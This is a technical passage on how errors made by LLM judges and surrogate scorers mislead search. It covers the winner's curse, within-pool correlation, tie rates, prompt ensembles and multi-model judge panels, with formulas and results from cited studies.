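The study is a warning for scorers that use token probabilities, because comparing the probabilities of fixed options was one of the methods whose results changed most with the prompt. A scorer that uses the probability of "better" works in much the same way, so its test should include prompts with different labels, such as letters instead of words.

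An auditor can use the saved raw answers to separate the two causes by counting unreadable answers under each prompt, correcting the extraction by hand for a sample, and computing the variance split again. Refusals need a separate count, because if a program recorded a refusal as a score of zero, the search would discard a candidate that the model never scored. In JudgeSense, one Claude Sonnet model refused about a quarter of the relevance questions, which came from a medical collection.

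## How scoring errors mislead a search

A configuration can have the highest score because it is good, because the surrogate's score for it is too high, or, often, for both reasons. The top score therefore tends to be an overestimate even when the scores are right on average, an effect called the winner's curse. Its size is easy to calculate for a simple model of the errors.

### The size of the winner's curse

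Suppose the true values $t_i$ of $K$ candidates follow a bell curve with standard deviation $s$. Each score $x_i$ also contains an error $b$ that is the same for every candidate, and an independent, normally distributed error $\varepsilon_i$ with standard deviation $e$:

$$x_i = t_i + b + \varepsilon_i.$$

The variances of the true values and the independent errors add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2+e^2}$. Let $\kappa_K$ be the average maximum of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve, which is about 1.03 for 4 draws and 1.77 for 16. (It is unrelated to the $\kappa$ in the upper confidence bound.) On average, the winner's score leads the pool's average score by

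$$\text{measured lead} = \kappa_K\sqrt{s^2+e^2}.$$

Only part of this lead is real. When true values and errors both follow bell curves, the best estimate of a candidate's true lead is its measured lead times the share of the scores' variance that comes from true values:

$$\text{true lead} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\times\text{measured lead} = \frac{\kappa_K\,s^2}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}.$$

With 16 candidates and $s = e = 1$ point of accuracy, the winner's measured lead is 2.50 points on average, but its true lead is 1.25. The best of the 16 has an average true lead of 1.77 points, so the search gets 71% of the possible gain. Training with the winner corrects its score, so the search wastes one run and misses a better configuration. If the search returns the winner untested, the winner's accuracy will on average be 1.25 points lower than predicted.

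| Candidates | True spread $s$ | Error $e$ | Measured lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.98 | 1.58 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 1 | 1.82 | 0.11 |

A larger pool increases both the true lead and the overstatement. The last row resembles a late round, when the candidates are nearly equal in quality. The winner's score still leads by 1.82 points, but almost all of that lead comes from scoring error.

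In the predictions that Bansal and colleagues collected, a predicted gain of 10 units corresponded to an average real gain of only about 6 to 8 units.

### Errors that more samples don't remove

The shared error $b$ adds the same amount to the winner's score and the pool's average, so it cancels in both formulas. The prompt effect cancels in the same way when a search uses a single prompt.

The candidate-specific error can have two parts. Sampling noise changes with every call, while a systematic preference, such as a liking for long programs, stays the same. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma_e$ and the preference shifts candidates' scores with standard deviation $\tau$ (tau), averaging $R$ calls per candidate gives

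$$e^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{R}.$$

Suppose each part accounts for half of the error variance in the example with 16 candidates. Averaging ten calls raises the winner's true lead from 1.25 to 1.42 points, but more calls cannot raise it above about 1.45. The winner's score would still lead by about 2.2 points.

The prompt test in the previous section can miss such a preference. If the model favours long programs under every prompt, the test counts the extra points as part of the candidate effect $a_c$, as though the programs were better. Detecting the preference requires real results. Zheng and colleagues checked a rule that always picked the more complex of two machine-learning programs, and it was right 50.8% of the time. A surrogate that favoured complexity on such tasks would therefore gain almost nothing and would add an error that every repeated call shares.

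LLM judges have preferences of this kind, although the evidence comes from outside search. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) had five models answer 80 questions and judge all the answers, then simulated rankings with five judge calls per question. When one randomly chosen judge made all five calls, the top model differed from the whole panel's choice in 51% of simulations. Rotating the judges reduced this to 20% with the same number of calls. Qwen 2.5 7B tied for first when it was the judge but came last when the whole panel judged.

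That study used the panel's average as the reference, so it couldn't reveal preferences that all five judges share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives an example of such a preference. LLM judges' ratings of verbosity had a correlation of 0.87 with response length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Adding more LLM judges wouldn't correct that difference.

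Some differences between judges are harmless. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public services, scores varied two to four times as much across three judges as across reruns of one judge. Some of this variation came from differences in strictness, as one judge averaged 0.90 on faithfulness and another 0.82. If a search uses only one judge, a constant difference in strictness shifts every candidate's score equally and doesn't change their ranking.

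### When the search moves towards the errors

The formulas assume that the errors are equally large for all candidates. But a search often creates new candidates from high-scoring ones, which can lead it towards the candidates the surrogate overrates most. *Janus* (2026) shows this with a green fluorescent protein. A conventional surrogate, trained on proteins close to the natural one, guided a search through more distant variants. Predicted scores rose to about 5.6 while measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9.

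That surrogate was a trained model that the search never updated. In the tuning loop, each training run adds a result to the LLM's prompt, so a bad result can correct later predictions. A search that runs for many generations on scores alone has no training results to correct its predictions.

*Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) attributes a similar failure to the size of the candidate pool. The score was a network's result after one pass through the training data, and the outcome was its result after 20 passes. In a test with a standard image classifier, score and outcome were almost uncorrelated across candidates. Brute-force search through thousands of candidates had the highest average score of five methods but the worst average outcome. According to the study, language models avoided the problem because they proposed at most 270 candidates.

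Under the bell-curve model, pool size alone can't explain this. Even when scores carry no information, the winner is on average as good as a random choice, and a larger pool never makes it worse. A real loss requires another cause, such as a few poor candidates with unusually large scoring errors. The brute-force method may also have produced worse candidates before any scoring. Testing random picks from its pool would have separated these two explanations, but the study didn't do so.

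### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Many searches keep one current solution and replace it whenever a new candidate scores higher. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much the scores in such a loop differ from true performance. In their main study, a Qwen2.5 model wrote four new versions of its own instructions in each of 20 generations. The loop scored each version on a small, fixed set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions, a rule called greedy acceptance.

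These scores were noisy because the test sets were small. Fixed rules marked the answers, so the noise did not come from an LLM surrogate. If an instruction gives 50% accuracy, its score on 16 random questions has a standard deviation of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 3.1 on 256.

Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 held-out questions that the loop never used. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages (Banking77) and solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Inflation in the table is the final score minus held-out accuracy, averaged over eight runs. All figures are in percentage points.

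| Model and task | Inflation, 16 questions | Inflation, 256 questions | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 17.3 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| 7B, TREC | 16.6 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | 13.2 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 19.6 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The larger set also produced clearly better instructions on TREC, but the differences on the other two tasks were small compared with the variation between runs.

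Requiring a candidate to beat the current solution can add to the bias. Suppose a rewrite lowers accuracy by 5 points and the measured difference has a standard deviation of 5 points. The loop accepts such a rewrite about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurements overestimate the change in accuracy by 7.6 points on average, so the rewrite seems to gain 2.6 points when it actually loses 5. In separate runs where Hu and Tang measured every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first generation were real improvements.

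The bell-curve model roughly predicted how much a loop overstated the gain when it accepted a rewrite in its first generation. With 16 questions, the model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, and the actual average was 9.1. Its predictions were much less accurate for individual tasks, with errors of up to about 6 points. When the current instructions had already won an earlier round, each new acceptance overstated the gain by only 5.2 points, while the model predicted 9.7. A likely reason is that the earlier win came with a lucky score, which made those instructions harder to beat.

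### Stricter rules for accepting a candidate

An obvious remedy is to demand more evidence before replacing the current solution. Hu and Tang tested three such rules:

- A significance test accepts a rewrite only if chance would rarely produce such a large improvement.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepts it only if it also wins on the other half.
- A calibrated rule estimates from an earlier run how good rewrites usually are, corrects the measured gains accordingly and accepts a rewrite only if the corrected gain is positive.

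None of the alternative acceptance rules reliably beat greedy acceptance over whole runs. With 16 questions, the calibrated rule ended 2.1 points below greedy acceptance on average and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points below, though neither difference was statistically significant. The significance test lost 7.4 and 12.3 points on TREC because it rejected nearly every candidate, including real improvements.

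The calibrated rule helped when the researchers tested decisions one at a time on fresh questions. Its decisions were 0.77 points better than greedy ones on average, mainly because it accepted a rewrite in 8% of cases instead of 44%. In a whole run, a lucky score may already make the current solution somewhat harder to replace, so a stricter rule mostly causes the search to miss more improvements.

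When the number of answers to score is fixed, using more questions per candidate makes the scores more accurate but lets the search consider fewer candidates. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, a program that evolves instructions, with either 16 or 256 validation questions and the same total number of answers to score. After 2,250 answers, the version with 16 questions had 91 candidates in its pool and the version with 256 had 9. On TREC, the reported gain was 45.0 points with 16 questions and 17.0 with 256, but the real gains were similar, at 18.5 and 19.0. A noisy surrogate can therefore be worth using if it lets the search consider many more candidates, provided nobody treats the final score as a measure of the real gain.

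Correcting the reported gain takes much less work than correcting every decision. In the loops with 16 questions, scoring the starting and final instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the loop's 1,280-evaluation budget. In the tuning example, the equivalent is to measure the final configuration on data not used to choose it.

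*Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?* (2026) describes a method that also uses new evaluations to choose the final candidate. It retests all valid candidates, drops the weaker ones and tests the rest further. However, its first round averages the new results with those from the search, so some of the luck in the search results still affects the choice.

The winner's curse formula also applies to an LLM surrogate, because it depends only on the size of the errors, not their source. The remedies work less well, however. Adding questions reduces the noise from a small test set, but repeated calls to the same surrogate don't reduce a systematic preference. A significance test on repeated scores would also treat that preference as a real difference. For example, if a judge favours the longer of two programs in 20 calls out of 20, the result is highly significant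 even if the longer program is no better.

A lucky current solution may also give less protection. A rewrite of an overrated program often keeps the feature that the surrogate overrates, so both programs have the same error. That error cancels when the two are compared, and the current program is no harder to beat than if it had been scored correctly.

### Good overall agreement and poor choices

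Eddie Landesberg's *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* shows that the correlation between scores and real results can be a misleading check for these problems. GPT-5 rated four responses to each of 5,000 user prompts from 0 to 100. The test selected the highest-rated response for each prompt, breaking ties at random, and involved no further search. Landesberg compared these choices with reference quality scores from an existing dataset, which are themselves only estimates.

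The main measure is recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{average quality of chosen} - \text{average quality of random choice}}{\text{average quality of best} - \text{average quality of random choice}}.$$

The judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many builders would accept. But recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best response for 31.6% of prompts, compared with 25% for random choice.

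Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts. Some prompts had better responses overall than others, and these differences accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores. They don't help in choosing between four responses to the same prompt. Landesberg removed them by subtracting each prompt's average from its ratings and reference scores, which left a within-prompt correlation of 0.27.

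A surrogate used for tuning may correctly predict accuracies of about 95% on an easy dataset and 70% on a hard one. Its predictions would then correlate highly with the actual accuracies across both datasets, even if it could not rank the configurations for either one.

The winner's curse formulas explain why the within-prompt correlation matters. The best candidate has an average true lead of $\kappa_K s$, so without ties

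$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\kappa_K s^2/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}}{\kappa_K s} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2+e^2}},$$

which is exactly the correlation between scores and true values among competing candidates. For $s=e$, it is the 71% found above. For GPT-5, the formula predicts 27%, a little higher than the 21.0% that Landesberg measured.

Ties are a plausible reason for the shortfall. GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings and gave equal ratings to 67% of the pairs of responses to the same prompt. At least two responses shared the top rating on 99% of prompts. If three of four responses tie for first place, picking one of them at random finds the best response at most a third of the time.

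Landesberg rounded the ratings to 20 levels to test whether coarse ratings caused the problem. Almost nothing changed, but the ratings already had only about 20 values, so the test was weak evidence. In a separate calculation, reducing a continuous score to 20 levels lowered recovery only from 57.6% to 54.9%, while reducing it to five levels lowered recovery to 40.8%. Twenty levels are enough if a judge uses them evenly, so the problem is probably that GPT-5 gave most competing responses the same few ratings.

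Five other judges rated the responses to a sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

In every case, recovery was within 6 percentage points of the within-prompt correlation, as the formula suggests. The overall correlation was always higher.

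Including candidates that are easy to reject can make a scorer look better than it is. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery rose from 21.0% to 67.2%, although it separated the original four responses no better than before. The results of Bansal and colleagues may also be too favourable, because half of their test consisted of deliberately harmful changes, which a search wouldn't normally propose.

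A small pilot came closer to the usual practice of sampling several candidates from one model. GPT-4.1-mini chose among four responses from Llama 3.3 70B for each of 24 prompts, and GPT-5.2 provided the reference scores. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The exact figure means little with so few prompts, but the pilot shows that the two measures can differ widely.

### Comparing candidates to break the ties

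If a judge gives equal ratings to responses it could tell apart, asking it to compare them directly should help. Landesberg tested this with GPT-5 on 7,000 pairs. Ties fell from 59.8% with separate ratings to 3.9% with comparisons, and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. Among the pairs with equal ratings but different reference scores, GPT-5 picked the better response about 78% of the time. The gain is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response, which was easy to spot.

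Choosing the best of four candidates is harder, and the evidence is mixed. An analysis that combined the available comparisons for each prompt raised recovery from 20.7% to 51.3%, but almost no prompt had all six comparisons. In stricter tests with all six, comparisons did worse than separate ratings. GPT-4.1-mini's recovery was 26.2% with separate ratings and 12.3% with comparisons on 100 prompts, while GPT-5's was 79.8% with ratings and 68.6% with comparisons on 40 prompts. The comparisons also used more than twice as many tokens.

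Those results don't prove that separate ratings are better in general. GPT-5's recovery with ratings was 79.8% in the strict test but only 21.0% in the main study, so the two tests must differ in more than the number of comparisons. A builder should test both formats on pools as large as the search will use, since success on pairs may not carry over to larger pools.

For 490 pairs of responses, Landesberg asked GPT-5 to state the probability that response A was better than response B, and separately computed that probability from the token probabilities. The gap between predicted and observed rates, averaged over five probability ranges with equal weight (unlike in the ECE), was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When the token probability of A averaged 98%, A was better only 61% of the time.

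Stated probabilities were still unreliable in the middle of the range. In cases where GPT-5 gave candidate A an average 69% chance of being better, A was better 46% of the time. A search that treated these numbers as the probability of improvement would run real evaluations on candidates with less than an even chance of improving.

### What to measure before relying on a scorer

A useful test has to include the candidates that would compete for the same real evaluation. For the tuning example, finished jobs on similar datasets can supply them:

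1. Collect configurations with measured accuracies and group them into pools. Each pool should come from one dataset and one stage of a search.
2. Give the surrogate the history that was available at that stage, and have it score the whole pool.
3. Let it choose the configuration with the highest score, breaking ties at random.
4. Compute the measures below for early and late pools separately.

| Measure | Calculation | Value for random choice |
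|---|---|---|
| Recovery | The formula above, with averages over all pools | 0% |
| Top-1 accuracy | Share of pools in which the surrogate chooses the best configuration | 5% with 20 candidates |
| Tie rate | Share of pairs in the same pool with equal scores | Depends on the scores |
| Within-pool correlation | Correlation after subtracting each pool's average from its scores and results | 0 |

Recovery and top-1 accuracy can differ widely. Suppose four configurations reach 90.0%, 89.9%, 86.1% and 86.0%, for an average of 88%. A surrogate that picks the one with 89.9% misses the best configuration but recovers 95% of the possible gain over the average. Recovery is therefore the more useful measure for tuning. Top-1 accuracy matters more when only the best candidate is useful, such as when only one of several attempted proofs is correct.

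The tie rate and the within-pool correlation help explain low recovery. If many scores are equal, a finer scale or comparisons may help. If few scores are tied and the correlation is close to zero, the surrogate probably can't tell the candidates apart, and a new output format is less likely to help.

Comparing rankings also requires a rule for ties. *LEVI* (2026) compares candidates' scores on a small set of test examples with their scores on the full set. A pair of candidates counts as agreement if it ties on both sets, gets partial credit if it ties on only one, and counts as disagreement if the order reverses. Leaving out tied pairs would make a surrogate look better than it is. In Landesberg's main study, GPT-5 agreed with the reference on 67.6% of the untied pairs, but on 55.2% when each unresolved tie counted as half right.

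Landesberg suggests that choosing the best of four becomes worthwhile at a within-prompt correlation of about 0.4. He also estimates that 25% recovery requires a correlation of 0.17, but GPT-5 recovered only 21.0% with a correlation of 0.27. The threshold may therefore be optimistic for scorers with many ties, and measuring recovery directly is safer.

Lei and Cooper reported final regret for their searches, but it cannot replace these measures because it also depends on the proposer and the acquisition function. Calibration cannot replace them either. When Landesberg recalibrated the five judges without changing the order of their ratings, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 percentage points.

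Because training runs are noisy, the configuration with the highest measured accuracy was probably a little lucky. This makes the possible gain look larger than it is, so measured recovery is too low. Retraining the top few configurations with new random seeds reduces this error. Testing on only a few pools also makes the results imprecise. If the surrogate chooses the best configuration in 10 of 20 pools, the 95% confidence interval for its top-1 accuracy runs from 27% to 73%.

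## Averaging over prompts and over possible scores

When a scorer's errors are larger than the differences between candidates, the obvious remedy is to score each candidate several times and average the results. Repeating the same prompt reduces only the noise between calls. Changing the prompt between calls also reduces errors caused by a particular wording or layout. If the program has access to token probabilities, it can also average over the possible scores within a single answer, weighting each score by its probability.

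### Building a prompt ensemble

Prompt ensembling means scoring each candidate under several prompts that ask for the same thing and combining the results. For the tuning example, it could go like this:

1. Write several versions of the scoring prompt, or have a language model reword one.
2. Vary the layout of the history, for example a table in one version and sentences in another. Shuffle the past runs each time, as LLAMBO does.
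3. Score every configuration under every version.
4. Put the scores on a common scale. Subtract each prompt's average over the pool and add back the average over all prompts.
5. Combine each configuration's scores by their mean, median or average rank.
6. Keep the spread of its scores as a signal of uncertainty.

The prompt versions must be equivalent, and even a small omission can make them differ in substance. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) requires the task, the inserted content, the answer format, the amount of reasoning and the scoring method to stay the same. In a test on multiple-choice questions, one of five prompts left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Messing dropped that prompt, and the other four accounted for 2.7% of the variance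 in the final estimate. Counting the cut-off responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share to 70%. Verma and colleagues found that changes such as deleting a rule about the default score could shift a judge's agreement with the correct grades by 1 to 5 percentage points.

The best way to combine the scores depends on what can go wrong. The mean is the most precise choice when the errors follow a bell curve, but one misread answer can distort it badly. If four prompts give 90.8, 91.0, 91.1 and 91.2, and the program reads a fifth answer as 0.9, the mean is 73.0 and the median is 91.0. Ranks suit prompts that use different ranges, but they discard the size of the differences between candidates' scores, which are needed to calculate expected improvement.

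### What the average can and cannot remove

With $m$ prompts and $r$ repeats of each, the variance of the averaged score's error is

$$\text{error variance} = \sigma_{\text{shared}}^2 + \frac{\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{sampling}}^2}{mr}.$$

The shared part is the error that stays the same under every prompt, such as a bias toward long programs. For ranking, the prompt part is the interaction between candidate and prompt from the variance split. For expected improvement or a fixed cut-off, it also includes the shift that a prompt causes in all scores.

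Suppose the three variances are 4, 9 and 4, in squared points of accuracy, and the budget allows twelve calls per configuration. The last column applies the recovery formula from the discussion of the winner's curse, assuming the candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 points.

| Prompts | Repeats of each | Error variance | Typical error (points) | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
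| 1 | 12 | 13.3 | 3.7 | 63% |
| 3 | 4 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 74% |
| 6 | 2 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 78% |
| 12 | 1 | 5.1 | 2.3 | 80% |

A single call has an error variance of 17 and a recovery of 59%, and eleven more calls with the same prompt improve these figures very little. The sampling term is the same in every row because it depends only on the total number of calls, so a new prompt is at least as good as another repeat if it is equivalent and costs no more. Adding prompts cannot bring the variance below 4 or the recovery above 83%.

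The spread of the twelve answers doesn't measure the error of their average. With one prompt, the answers have a standard deviation of 2 points, but the typical error is 3.7. With twelve prompts, the standard deviation is 3.6 and the typical error is 2.3, so the spread overstates the error. Dividing the spread by $\sqrt{12}$, the usual formula for the error of an average, gives 1.0, which understates the error because the formula ignores error that the answers share. The spread can still show which candidates get different scores from different prompts.

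### Tests of prompt ensembles

Nearly all the evidence comes from LLM judges that were not part of a search. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 12 datasets, using the original prompt for each task and four rewordings by Claude 3 Opus. People who compared the prompts in pairs rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. When the same prompt was run five times, agreement was 0.89 on a chance-corrected scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement across the five wordings averaged 0.40 in the paper's breakdown by task, although its text gives 0.24.

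Three of the datasets had human scores. The table shows the correlation between those scores and the judges' scores under several ways of combining the five prompts.

| Dataset | Original prompt alone | Most common score | Mean | Score with over half the votes | The same, with the mean as fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld (match with a reference text) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
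| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena (open-ended answers) | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Averaging beat the original prompt on all three datasets, by 0.05 to 0.12. Subasic and colleagues favour accepting a score only when more than half of the prompts agree on it, but this leaves out items where no score has a majority, which are probably the hardest to judge. Using the mean for those items gives every item a score, but the rule then did worse than the mean alone on two of the three datasets. A search that has to rank its whole pool should start with the mean.

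Subasic and colleagues did not test a single prompt with five calls, so they acknowledge that repeated judging may explain part of the gain. They ran the judges at a temperature close to zero, where repeated calls mostly agree, so repeating one prompt would probably have added little. Five samples from one prompt at a higher temperature would have been a fairer comparison.

They also report that combining prompts gave more reliable results than combining models. Reliability here means agreement, though, and one model's answers to five prompts can agree because they share the model's mistakes.

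There is some direct evidence that averaging over prompts improves calibration. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) reports that sampling answers across paraphrases of a prompt improved a model's calibration without lowering its accuracy. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) averaged confidence over reworded instructions for models that control robots from images and written instructions. This lowered the calibration error on all three sets of tasks, and the error generally kept falling as the number of rewordings grew. The closest result for a surrogate is LLAMBO's gain from shuffling its examples.

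*AURORA* (2025) applies this averaging in a setting closer to search. It averages a judge's verdicts over several prompts to label the steps of a written solution, then trains a smaller model on those labels to score reasoning steps. The prompts include the reference answer, so the judge's task is easier than a surrogate's.

### How many prompts to pay for

In the example above, using three prompts with one call each reduces the error variance to 8.3, which is two thirds of the reduction that averaging can achieve. Twelve prompts achieve 92% of it but need four times as many calls. Whether even three prompts are worthwhile depends on the prompt variance for the model and task.

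For some judges, changing the prompt has very little overall effect on scores. Messing analysed 141 responses from a safety benchmark, scored by three judge models. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average safety score, disagreement between judges about particular responses for 16.7%, and the prompt's overall effect for less than 0.5%. Another 12.4% came from prompts affecting the judges differently. Using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error of the average by a projected 49%, with nine times as many scoring calls. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repeats would cut it by only another 5%, with 120 times as many calls.

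These projections don't carry over directly to a search, because a search acts on single candidates. Noise between repeats nearly averages out over 141 responses, but Messing found it was large for single responses.

Results from one judge may not apply to another. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that, across several tasks and languages, the prompting strategy alone explained 1.2% of the variance in scores, while its interaction with the judge explained 5.6%. On mathematics, the interaction explained 29.7%, more than the 22.2% explained by the judge alone. The strategies differed in more than wording, so these percentages are an imperfect guide to the effect of paraphrasing a prompt.

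A pilot with the search's own model can supply the missing numbers, but three prompts may be too few to estimate some of them. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) finds that three phrasings give only an imprecise estimate of the variance between phrasings. By the small-sample formula given earlier, the relative error of the corresponding standard deviation is about 50%. The interaction is easier to estimate because every candidate contributes. With 20 candidates and three prompts, the relative error of its standard deviation would be roughly 11% if noise between repeats is small. A builder who only needs a ranking can therefore learn more from a small pilot than one who needs accurate absolute scores.

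Another way to make fewer model calls is to use extra prompts only for doubtful cases. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first prompt's score would match the majority, and ran the other prompts only when it predicted a mismatch. They calculate that this takes 1.99 calls per item instead of 5. But the classifier recognises 69% of stable items, and they count this as 69% of all items. If 44% of items are stable, as they report, and the classifier misses 15% of the unstable ones, the average is about 3 calls. The classifier was also trained on roughly 370,000 labelled examples, far more than a new search would have.

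Messing's study of Chatbot Arena is more encouraging for a search that acts on scores. Arena collects human votes on pairs of chatbot answers, and three judges scored 4,676 of these pairs under five prompts each. Averaging over judges and prompts raised agreement with the human vote from 67.0% to 72.5% when the judges rated each answer, and from 68.3% to 69.6% when they compared the two. It also reduced the winner's curse, which is the rating a developer gains from luck by submitting many versions of a model and reporting only the best. With 27 versions, the expected gain is 56 points with one judge and one prompt, 46 with either five prompts or three judges, and 32 with both.

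### Estimating a hundred prompts from a few calls

Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, developed PromptEval, a method that estimates how a model would perform under every prompt in a large set without running them all. It treats the results as a table with a row for each prompt and a column for each test question, and works as follows:

1. Pick one of the prompts with the fewest results so far, then one of the questions with the fewest results that it hasn't yet been paired with. Run that pair, and repeat until the budget is gone.
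2. Fit a model in which prompt $i$ has a level $\theta_i$ and question $j$ a difficulty $\beta_j$, so that

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_i-\beta_j)}}.$$

3. Fill the empty cells with the model's predictions, and average each row.

The better versions also use features of a prompt's text to estimate its performance level, so results from one prompt help estimate the level of others with similar text. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, PromptEval accurately estimated the spread of performance across 100 prompts using only as many evaluations as running two prompts in full.

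The researchers also applied PromptEval to an LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, which graded the answers of four models under 100 judge prompts. PromptEval used only about 2% of the grades. Its estimates of how each model's win rate varied across prompts were off by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on average. Simply averaging the same sample gave errors of 6.5 to 7.7 points. The ranking of the four models changed in 36% of the prompts.

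PromptEval estimates an average for each prompt over many questions, whereas a search needs an average for each candidate over several prompts. The same kind of model could correct for strict and lenient prompts when different candidates get different ones. But like Choi and colleagues' model, it has no interaction term, so it can't correct ranking errors that arise when a prompt's strictness differs between candidates. With three calls per candidate, using the same three prompts for the whole pool is simpler and ranks at least as well, because the prompts' overall strictness cancels exactly when candidates are compared. Spreading the calls over twelve prompts helps when the absolute scores matter, since the average strictness of twelve prompts varies less than that of three.

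### Panels of different models

Averaging over prompts does not remove the model's own preferences, but averaging over different models might help if they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine judge models from seven companies on four tests. In three of them, the models judged the relation between short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. In the fourth, RewardBench, they chose the better of two responses.

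If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent judges that would be worth as much as a panel of $k$ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

| Test | Best single judge | Majority of nine | Independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 71.8% | 72.0% | 2.2 |
| SNLI | 84.2% | 77.7% | 2.4 |
| AlphaNLI | 91.2% | 88.7% | 2.5 |
| RewardBench | 95.5% | 92.7% | 2.0 |

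On MNLI the correlation was 0.39, so even an unlimited number of such judges would be equivalent to only $1/0.39 \approx 2.6$ independent ones. When all nine judges agreed on an item, they were wrong 9% of the time. Rewording the prompt for the whole panel left the effective number of independent judges, $n_{\text{eff}}$, almost unchanged, and having the judges write out their reasoning lowered it to 1.9. Weighting the judges by their accuracy barely helped.

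The formula for prompts follows the same logic. With variances of 4, 9 and 4, the errors of two single calls under different prompts have a correlation of $4/17 \approx 0.24$, so averaging one call from each of twelve prompts reduces the error variance about as much as averaging 3.3 calls with independent errors.

Kohli's comparison puts panels at a disadvantage because the best judge can only be identified with labelled answers. The winner's curse also inflates the top judge's score, but with 1,000 items per test the effect is too small to explain a gap of 6.5 points. The nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy on MNLI, so the panel did 4.5 points better than the expected result of picking a judge at random. A panel is therefore a reasonable choice for a builder with no labelled cases, but a builder who has them may do better to pick the most accurate judge and use the remaining calls for more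 prompts.

Other studies also found limited benefits from combining models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open models were equivalent to 3.5 independent judges, and that neither mixing model families nor varying the prompt style or training seed removed the shared errors. In *Debatable Intelligence* (2025), where judges rated debate speeches, combining three weak models gained 5 points, but combining strong ones had no effect. Tian and colleagues' fuser did better than a vote, but only when it used the right model.

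### The expected score

A model that answers "8" may have been close to answering 7 or 9. The most likely score hides this, while the expected score uses all the probabilities:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\sum_k k\,p_k}{\sum_k p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of score $k$. The division matters when some probability falls on tokens that aren't scores. In the earlier example, the model gave 7, 8 and 9 probabilities of 24%, 67% and 9%, so the expected score is 7.8. If another candidate has 9%, 67% and 24%, its expected score is 8.2. The most likely score is 8 for both, so a search that used it would see a tie.

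Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regression-aware Inference with LLMs*, derive which summary to use from the cost of an error. For a prediction $v$ and a result $y$ with mean $\mu$,

$$\text{average of } (y-v)^2 = \mathrm{Var}(y) + (\mu-v)^2,$$

so the mean gives the lowest squared error. For absolute error, raising $v$ slightly helps in the cases where $y$ is above it and hurts where $y$ is below, and the two balance at the median. When only an exact match counts, the best answer is the single most likely score, or mode.

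Their example is a product review to which the model gives one star with probability 0.3, three stars with 0.3 and five stars with 0.4. The expected errors work out as follows:

| Prediction | Squared error | Absolute error | Chance of an exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (mode) | 6.00 | 1.80 | 40% |
| 3 (median) | 2.80 | 1.40 | 30% |
| 3.2 (mean) | 2.76 | 1.44 | 0% |

These figures are right only if the model's probabilities are calibrated.

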